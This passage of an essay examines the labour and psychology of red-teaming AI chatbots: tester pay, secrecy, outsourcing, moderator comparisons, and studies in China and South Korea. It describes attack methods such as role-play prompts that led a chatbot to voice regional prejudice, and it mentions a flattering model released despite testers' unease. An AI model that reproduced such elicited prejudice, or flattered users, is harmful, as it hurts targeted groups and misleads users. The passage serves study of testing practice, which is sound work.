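Writing the criteria is harder. A user who has slept for three hours, feels wonderful and wants help spending his savings on a new business may be entering a manic episode. A psychiatrist would probably suspect this, but an engineer might see an enthusiastic customer. Clinicians are worth paying for when testers need to recognise an illness. In the medicine example, someone with medical training has to say what the chatbot should tell a patient who has stopped taking her antidepressants.

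Measuring the chatbot's effects on people requires different skills: choosing a valid measure, assigning people at random, keeping them in the study and looking after those who become distressed. A psychologist, epidemiologist or economist may have these skills. A clinician who has never run a trial may not, so hiring a few therapists to read transcripts does not cover this work.

Few changes to a chatbot justify a trial with hundreds of people. Adding memory, a voice or a new personality might, because each could alter how people relate to the chatbot over months. For a new crisis message, a company can instead have a clinician approve the wording and a programmer check that the message appears.

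## Who does the testing and what it costs them

A company that wants somebody to play Martin for a week can ask one of its engineers, pay strangers by the task, invite a psychologist or look for volunteers. As Gillespie and colleagues point out, employees have secure jobs and usually understand how the model works, but they may not be free to refuse the task or to complain about it in public. Arrangements vary, but these are typical:

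| Tester | What the tester can see | Pay | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Sometimes the model's inner workings | Salary | Little, because of company norms and non-disclosure agreements |
| Contracted worker | Usually instructions and a chat window | By the task or the hour | Little where the contract requires secrecy |
| Outside expert | Often a version that the public doesn't have yet | Money, free use of the model, job prospects or prestige | A non-disclosure agreement usually limits it |
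| Contest volunteer | A chat window, for models whose makers agree to take part | None, apart from prizes | Depends on the organisers and the companies |
| Member of an affected group | The same chatbot as the public | $38 a session in the Korean study below | The researchers publish |

Accounts differ on what experts earn. Gillespie and colleagues write that AI companies reward experts with prestige, credits for using the model and job opportunities instead of money. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a document in which OpenAI stresses fair compensation. Both accounts may be accurate, but for different projects.

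### The comparison with content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with content moderation, the work of finding and removing violent, hateful or sexual posts on social media. Their article is an essay, not a field study, and they say it uses no internal information from Microsoft, where all four worked.

Early social-media platforms let their own staff decide what was harmful. Their rule of thumb was to take down a post if it made them feel bad. These employees often underestimated harms to women and minorities because few of them had experienced any. AI companies also began with lists of harms they wrote themselves. A 28-year-old engineer writing such a list may not consider harms to a widow who talks to a chatbot all night.

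The platforms later passed much of the work to contractors, often overseas, who had less job security and fewer legal protections. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies doing the same with crowdworkers and data firms. This outsourcing is likely to grow if, as *Locating Risk* (2025) describes, software is taking over routine labelling and leaving crowdworkers with the harder tasks, such as simulating harmful behaviour to test AI.

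The harm to moderators came to light late. Some developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued their employers, and many platforms were slow to offer support. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who called their red-teaming events safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. People may avoid a therapist because of stigma or fear of losing their jobs.

The comparison is convincing about secrecy and contracting, both already visible in red-teaming, but less convincing about health. A moderator may screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, while someone who tests a companion chatbot mostly reads text and knows they are talking to a machine. There is also little direct evidence about red-teamers' health. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content and interviewed 22, but only nine survey respondents and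 seven interviewees had done any red-teaming.

### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited participants through professional and social networks, then through referrals. The group included in-house testers, outsourced testers, engineers who tested on the side, university researchers and a risk management specialist. Only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

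Testers did not agree on what the job was. Those at outsourcing firms described imitating hackers to find security flaws, while others wanted to see how a system and its users reacted. Some worked from lists of forbidden words. One outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand terms and wrote messages to see whether the chatbot would repeat any. A list like this makes failures easy to count, but it would not catch a chatbot telling Martin he was allowed to protect his energy.

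Testing usually began after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before its release, when a serious flaw is expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In another, testers got a weather system to produce false disaster reports. The managers first considered using the reports to promote the product on social media, then grew furious and ordered the attacks to stop. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the least compliant one.

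The testers often had little standing to resist. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The Navy's submarine red team, by contrast, answered to a senior official outside the programme it was testing.

Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. A woman at the online retailer reported that managers had gradually given women all the testing for AI-generated pornography, after men left the team or complained that the work affected their lives. Ren and colleagues treat this as part of a wider pattern in which junior and marginalised people get the unpleasant work. Their evidence shows that the pornography case happens, but it comes mainly from one company, and a sample of 17 people, some recruited through others, can't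 give reliable rates for any of these problems.

### Testing a prejudice against oneself

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people in South Korea who had attended universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory word, and often assume their graduates are less able. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven who showed signs of trauma.

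Each participant had a short lesson in red-teaming and then spent 45 minutes trying to make a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express the prejudice. They received $38 for a session of 2 to 2.5 hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. They made 82 attacks and judged 52 successful.

Many attacks drew on the participants' own lives. One participant, a tutor, had heard that parents in some districts wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. The participant asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a *jibangdae* (a provincial university) and then phones a friend to talk about the tutor in a discriminatory way. Playing the parent, the chatbot said the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence, details the participant had not supplied.

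Participants also marked as harmful some chatbot replies that an outsider might have found encouraging, such as those that accepted discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts. The most common problem, which they noted 35 times, was that a reply assumed regional universities or their students were inferior.

The study did not have outsiders try the same attacks, so it can't show that outsiders would have missed these failures. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This difference in ratings is good evidence that the two groups judge differently, but not that insiders find more failures. In many of the attacks, including the tutor's, the participant also asked outright for the prejudice.

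Participants filled in questionnaires just before and just after the task. In the table, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

| Measure | Change | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
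| Self-esteem | Not significant | – | 0.24 |
| Positive feelings | Not significant | – | 0.71 |

If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of participants became more distressed. The fall in group esteem is much less certain, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for six tests.

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or believing the chatbot's insults. One felt that "the whole world" was speaking through the chatbot. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, and many were proud to have helped protect others from the same prejudice. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking one's own group from the effect of reading any offensive text, and it had no follow-up, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted.

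A company that asks people with a history of depression to play depressed users would face a similar trade-off. These testers might write more believable messages than an engineer would, but they could suffer more from the replies. Excluding the most vulnerable applicants, as Kim and colleagues did, is right, although it may remove some of the people who know the problem best.

### Playing a person for hours

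Karger and Schell found the faulty permission check in Multics without having to pretend to be anyone in distress. A tester who plays a suicidal user has to write what such a person might write, and answer every reply in character. The attack succeeds when the chatbot encourages the character to die. The tester then records the conversation and starts again with a slightly different character.

The closest evidence on this kind of role comes from acting. Pendse and colleagues cite research on actors who played patients with depression or cancer so that medical trainees could practise. Some of the actors began to have similar symptoms in daily life.

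Playing an abusive user is hard in a different way because the tester has to invent the abuse. This can lead to moral injury, the guilt and shame that people may feel after acting against their own moral beliefs. Much of the evidence that Pendse and colleagues give for it concerns people who did real harm, such as soldiers who had killed, which is very different from typing insults to a chatbot. A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is more like the tester's situation. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman when she made mistakes in a memory test, and showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

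Neither of these studies followed people who test chatbots, and an hour of stress does not amount to an illness. Pendse and colleagues also draw on interviews and press reports in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. In one set of interviews, red-teamers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise mostly felt positive about it, but they chose their own topics, mostly had short conversations and could stop taking tasks. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how the work affects someone whose job is to play suicidal teenagers all week.

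### Which protections have evidence behind them

Zhang and colleagues list several methods that researchers have studied for protecting people who look at disturbing pictures and videos: showing the material in greyscale, blurring it, muting the sound, and having viewers play Tetris immediately afterwards. According to Kim and colleagues, research on image moderation found that greyscale eased the burden on people without impairing their judgement, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. None of the visual methods helps with text such as suicide notes, because readers are upset by what it says.

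In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the practices of crowdwork websites and found that warnings are common, but how well they work is unclear. On social media, some warnings may make people more anxious before they see the content. Qian and colleagues also discussed possible warning designs with 15 task creators, 11 workers and three website representatives. The workers wanted specific warnings, while some task creators feared that too much detail would put workers off. Warnings also protect only workers who can afford to turn the task down.

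Pendse and colleagues recommend many other protections:

- From actors, they take "de-roling", in which testers deliberately separate themselves from the character, for instance by imagining it as another person or by using a separate computer profile for testing.
- From conflict photographers, they take the habit of watching for changes in one's own sleep, mood and drinking.
- From social work, they take the advice to give each person a variety of cases.

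These ideas are cheap and sensible, but Pendse and colleagues borrowed them from other professions and did not test them on red-teamers.

Kim and colleagues used six safeguards: a warning, screening, full pay for anyone who stopped early, monitoring by people trained in counselling, a meditation break and a debriefing. Distress still rose. But participants answered the second questionnaire before the meditation and the debriefing, so the figures don't show whether either helped. The researchers also did not test the safeguards separately.

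A company could test de-roling without much trouble by randomly assigning half its testers to spend the last ten minutes of each shift on it, then comparing the two groups' sleep and distress after a month. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group, by the formula in the previous section. Anthropic's 2022 exercise had more than enough workers for this.

### What authority the experts have

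Psychologists and clinicians take part as employees, consultants or panel members. Microsoft's red team includes a psychologist, and OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians about ChatGPT's replies. A clinician's experience with patients does not always carry over to a chatbot's users. A Chinese company in the study by Ren and colleagues invited psychologists to advise on a therapy chatbot. The psychologists knew the standard questionnaires but not how a chatbot works. Users grew impatient or confused when the chatbot asked the questions, so the company shortened the questionnaires.

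OpenAI also has a standing panel. The company's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising the company, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI, but the role it describes does not include the power to stop a release.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that all eight council members warned against the plan. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent and children to gain access. At one point, OpenAI's age check mistook about 12% of under-age users for adults.

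OpenAI kept working on the feature, but in early March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely. It said that it wanted to put other products first, that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay, and that the feature was still coming. The council may have contributed too, but outsiders can't tell how much.

In the published cases, experts advise and the company decides. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' unease. It would be hard to justify giving an appointed panel a veto, since even clinicians often disagree about a single reply. It would be more reasonable to require a company to publish its panel's advice and its own response before a release.

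### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have a good reason to keep some results confidential. Publishing a message that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison would help poisoners if the flaw had not yet been fixed. Karger and Schell also waited to publish until the holes in Multics were closed. Companies also withhold results to protect their reputations, and Ren and colleagues note that they have strong incentives not to disclose what their red teams find.

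Gillespie and colleagues answer that secrecy lets only the companies decide what counts as harm, and stops outside researchers from seeing which harms the companies neglect. Non-disclosure agreements have also kept content moderators from speaking about their working conditions. Pendse and colleagues point out that such agreements typically cover the vulnerabilities red-teamers discover, but may not cover how the work made them feel. They suggest that testers from different companies meet to talk about those feelings, perhaps through an association similar to the actors' unions. The association could also bargain for time to recover.

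The security argument for withholding findings is much weaker for relational harm. An attacker can't use a report that a chatbot never encourages a lonely man to see his friends, or figures on testers' pay, hours and resignations. Such a report could help someone who is suing the company, which explains a company's reluctance to publish it but is not a security reason for withholding it.
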